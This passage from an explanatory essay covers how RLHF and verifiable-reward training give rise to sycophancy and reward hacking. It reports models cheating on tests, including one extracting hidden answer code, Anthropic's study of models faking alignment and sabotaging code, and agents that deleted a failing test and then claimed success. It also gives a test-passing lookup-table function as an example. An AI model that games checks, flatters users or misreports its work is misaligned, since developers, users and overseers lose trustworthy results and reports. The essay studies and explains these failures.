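| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Approving a wrong output adds an error, and approving a right one removes an error. If correctness stayed the same, the extra approval of wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in errors. With the general reward, that is (9.4 + 7.4)/2 = 8.4 of the 9.4 points. For programs, it is all 14.3 points. With the task-specific reward, approval of wrong answers added 10.8 points,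 while approval of right answers fell by 4.8.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the RLHF-trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

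Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. RL itself doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, correctness rose and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read, so people judging an answer in three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But chatbot users seldom spend 15 minutes checking an answer either. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have raised its reward by answering more questions correctly. The study is good evidence that misplaced approval can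 grow under ordinary RLHF when checking is hard, but weaker evidence about how much it grows in commercial products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

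The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of fresh data and of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

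An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the button-based reward scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the button-based reward has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores 0.12 higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

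Before the release, OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the new version, a decision it later said was wrong.

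By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, let some volunteers try new versions early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It gave no figures that outsiders could use to judge how sycophantic the model had been or how much each change had contributed.

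The problem seems to have been misplaced approval from users more than a failure to predict what they would approve of. The button presses and trial results came from users themselves and were favourable. A few people sensed that something was wrong, which revealed the fault, but no metric recorded their impression. Some of the later concern was about serious harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode responded to a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Individual cases can't show how common such harm is, or how much of it the April update caused.

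### Ranking chatbots by votes

Approval also determines how chatbots rank in public. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the usual basis for training reward models. If two chatbots have scores s₁ and s₂, the chance that the first wins a vote is

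1/(1 + 10^((s₂ − s₁)/400))

The program chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points only 51.4%. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of a 10-point lead takes about 4,600 direct votes between the two chatbots.

Voters come from outside the companies and ask whatever they like, which makes the ranking harder to game than a fixed test. But Wen and colleagues point out that such votes often come from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on them. In so little time, voters can reward length, formatting and confidence just as paid raters do. Since 2024, the site's operators have also calculated rankings that adjust for length and formatting by including both in the statistical model they fit to the votes, but this method can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure.

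In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Many of the experimental version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena's operators complained that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed their rules. When they added the downloadable model to the ranking, it came 32nd.

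Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues from several universities and Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, published a critique of it, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release, and that a company could choose to publish only its best result. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts.

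The operators replied that any developer may test unreleased versions, that such tests help companies find out what users like, and that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. Private testing lets a company pick a lucky score. If 27 equally good versions each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove that error, so the operators' defence is stronger on this point than on the advantage of a version that had learned what wins a quick vote. That advantage would remain, because new voters would probably like the version for the same reasons.

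### Where sycophancy comes from

If approval training causes sycophancy, models should become sycophantic only when that training begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for when sycophancy starts in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some had been trained only to predict text, and others had also been trained on example answers or preferences.

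Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this mixes up how strongly a suggestion influences a model with how confident the model was to begin with. They measure a model's lead as the logarithm of the probability it gives its own answer divided by the probability it gives the suggested one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.2, for a lead of 1.10. The user suggests B, and the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.45. The lead has fallen by 1.35 to −0.25, so the model changes its answer. A model that began with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03 has a lead of 3.40. The same drop leaves it with a lead of 2.05, so it keeps its answer and looks more independent, although the suggestion influenced it just as much.

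Measured this way, sycophancy came partly from learning to predict text and partly from later training. Every model trained only to predict text shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. One would expect this from training on human writing, and some of it is sensible. These models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative, but every model with further training changed its answers more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the models with further training abandoned confident answers about as readily as uncertain ones.

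The study doesn't show that human approval caused all of the giving way, because the further training also includes imitating example answers. Yao and colleagues cite other recent results that conflict. In one 2026 study, the behaviour grew mainly when models learned from preferences, but in another, small models trained only on text gave way about half the time.

It is hard to judge from a single score whether newer chatbots are less sycophantic. The models in this study are much weaker than current commercial ones, and in earlier tests chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) argues that sycophancy is more than one tendency. It compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations. The resulting texts were so alike that a program reading them could identify the kind only 57.8%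 of the time, but the models' internal activity separated the kinds perfectly. A fix that reduces one kind might therefore leave another in place. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that research had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured stated intentions after a short exchange, so the lasting effects are unknown. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing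 to use that chatbot again. A reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have scored the sycophantic answers higher, even though those answers left people less willing to repair the relationship.

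## Passing tests as a measure of working software

A persuasive explanation can lead a rater to approve a broken program, but the program will still fail when someone runs it. Developers of language models have therefore turned to rewards based on automatic checks where possible. In mathematics, the check compares the model's final answer with a known one. In programming, unit tests run the model's code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

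*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a well-known example, learned to reflect on and check its own reasoning through large-scale RLVR.

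### From a reward model to a pass or fail

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, lists practical reasons to prefer scoring outputs with a program over a reward model. The check takes almost no resources to run, it gives the same result every time, and developers know exactly what they are rewarding. Flattery also can't change a test's result, whereas a reward model is an approximation with errors that training can exploit. But most requests for advice or conversation have no such check, so developers still need reward models for them.

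The training objective is almost the same as in RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward model's score with the checker's result, for example 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. According to the guide, the only remaining failure is an answer that passes without being correct. Many failures fit that description, because no finite set of tests can cover every input, and tests rarely measure whether other people can read and maintain the code.

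For larger programming tasks, training usually works as follows:

1. Developers take a real project's code as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, and give the model a description of the bug.
2. The model makes several separate attempts, in which it can read files, edit them and run commands.
3. A program runs hidden tests on each result and assigns the reward.
4. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

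Because training compares each attempt's score with the average, it reinforces cheating most strongly on problems that the model can seldom solve honestly. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If a model makes eight attempts at an easy task and all eight pass, one of them by cheating, every attempt scores the average and training reinforces none of them. If seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and one dishonest attempt passes, the average is 0.125. The dishonest attempt is 0.875 above it and each honest one is 0.125 below, so training reinforces the cheating.

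### A wrong function that passes its tests

Incorrect code can also pass its tests by accident. This Python function is supposed to return the median, the middle value of a list of numbers. The last three lines are its tests.

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]

assert median([5]) == 5
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([9, 7, 8, 1, 2]) == 7
```

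All three tests pass. But a list with an even number of entries has two middle values, and the median is their average. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the function returns 3 instead of 2.5. A model that knew the tests could write something much worse:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return {1: 5, 3: 2, 5: 7}[len(numbers)]
```

This version only counts the entries and looks up the answer the tests expect. It also passes all three tests, so both wrong functions earn the same reward as a correct one. Hiding the tests makes the lookup table hard to write, but the first wrong function would still pass. A fourth test with an even number of entries would catch both.

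*Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that training can make such accepted errors more common, so overoptimization is possible here too. A second, stricter checker that is kept out of training can help detect it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this method with four small open models. A leaky checker supplies the reward, and a strict one only audits the results. A growing gap between the two pass rates would indicate reward hacking.

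### Patches that pass and patches that people would use

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, combines bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that resolved them and the projects' own tests. A model is given a bug report and the old code, and writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break tests that the old code passed. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

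METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared the results of such tests with human review. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the model's patches by hand. None was ready to merge (add to the project) without further work.

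| Problem found in review | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests usually identified code that didn't do its main job, as intended, but passing them was almost no guide to whether the code had other problems. This is based on only four passing patches, though. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, four in a row would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The two projects also have unusually high standards. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken, so such a patch could still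 be a useful start.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50%.

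Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported bug.

METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models because maintainers would normally require them. But each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

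Reviewers may be even stricter when they know that a machine wrote the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that survey respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes that had passed automated checks than human-written ones. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they considered independent reasoning more important than tests when deciding whether to approve a change. Distrust of AI-written code can't easily explain METR's result, because the maintainers in that study didn't know who had written the patches.

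### When the tests are wrong

A test can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

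The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a model that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three, so models often fixed only the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

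OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems may therefore have made up most of the apparent room for improvement.

METR's result is compatible with OpenAI's, although it had seemed to show the opposite. METR's maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found only one problem out of 27 for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR asked whether the tests had wrongly rejected those particular patches, while OpenAI looked at difficult problems and asked whether the tests could reject correct solutions.

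Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced it in a later version. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. A score could therefore rise because a model had been trained on more of the benchmark, and OpenAI stopped reporting the results.

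OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common verdict was that the tests checked too little, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. The February audit was unlikely to find tests that checked too little, because it only covered problems that models often failed.

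The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a score, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks through lax tests, good guesses or knowledge of the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

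Developers build many training tasks the same way as these benchmarks, so their rewards probably have similar faults. Tests that are too lax reward unfinished work, while tests that are too strict penalize correct code and reward a model for guessing what the original programmer happened to write.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Copying a solution is reward hacking, and it can make a model's ability very hard to measure. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more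 often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding an answer as equal to working one out. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. In its report on the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

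Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models would look for an answer that wasn't available. Nine models had three attempts at each of 20 tasks from large open-source projects. Gui had blocked internet access and removed the later fixes from the projects' history. Nearly every model still searched for the fixes, in the history or elsewhere on the computer, and these searches were concentrated on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search was on a task where Gui considered such a search ordinary engineering.

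Gui believes that the models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answers. The models cheated mostly on hard tasks, which fits that explanation because training gives cheating the largest advantage there. But any model that tries honestly first and looks for help when it gets stuck would also cheat mostly on hard tasks. Gui had no access to the models' training, so the study can't settle the question. It also didn't include OpenAI's models.

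Rates of cheating differ widely between models. *CheatBench* (2026) covers ten kinds of task and behaviour, including software engineering and sycophancy. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives overall rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's results as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

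The two sets of figures aren't comparable, partly because they measure cheating differently. In its software engineering category, CheatBench counts a task if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. With five attempts per task, an agent that cheats in 10% of its runs would cheat at least once on about 41% of tasks. But on either measure, some models cheat far less than others, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of training on checkable rewards.

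A low cheating rate is hard to interpret. *CheatBench* warns that it shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the benchmark's designers had planned. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

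### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on tests changes how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in extra training documents, then trained it with RL on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks that were open to such cheating.

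The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, to fake agreement with its developers' aims and to attempt sabotage when it worked on code, including the code for the study. Training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours. Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent.

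One simple remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it didn't develop the other bad behaviour. This suggests that the harm came partly from what cheating implied about the model's role, not only from the cheating itself. The study is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other bad behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and picked vulnerable tasks.

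In 2026, according to IT Brew, AI agents pursuing the goals of evaluations also caused a series of security incidents.

### Evidence of real progress

Coding ability has still risen greatly under this training. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about one hour. GPT-5.6 Sol's was five hours even at the bottom of the confidence interval, with all detected cheating counted as failure. The comparison relies on automatically scored tasks and an estimate that METR doesn't call robust, but the difference is fivefold, so the estimate could be well off and still show an increase.

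The maintainers' reviews also showed progress beyond passing tests. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The acceptance rate rose little with Claude Opus 4, but more of its rejected patches worked and fell short only in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. This difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release.

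The Center for AI Safety, which developed CheatBench, also tests agents on projects of the kind that people post on freelance sites, a test further removed from the training reward. IT Brew reports that the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic now produce passable work on about a fifth of these projects, whereas the best agent a year earlier successfully completed 2.5%. The gain can't be credited to RL on checkable rewards alone, because the projects aren't all programming and models have also improved for other reasons.

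Higher test scores don't guarantee that a model saves programmers time. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The result is a poor guide to current tools because agents have improved so much since then, but it is a reminder that somebody has to check and repair what a model writes.

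How much a programmer needs to check an agent's work depends partly on whether the agent reports it honestly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had updated them all. At a rate of 2%, a programmer who runs 50 sessions a week would receive about one seriously misleading report each week.
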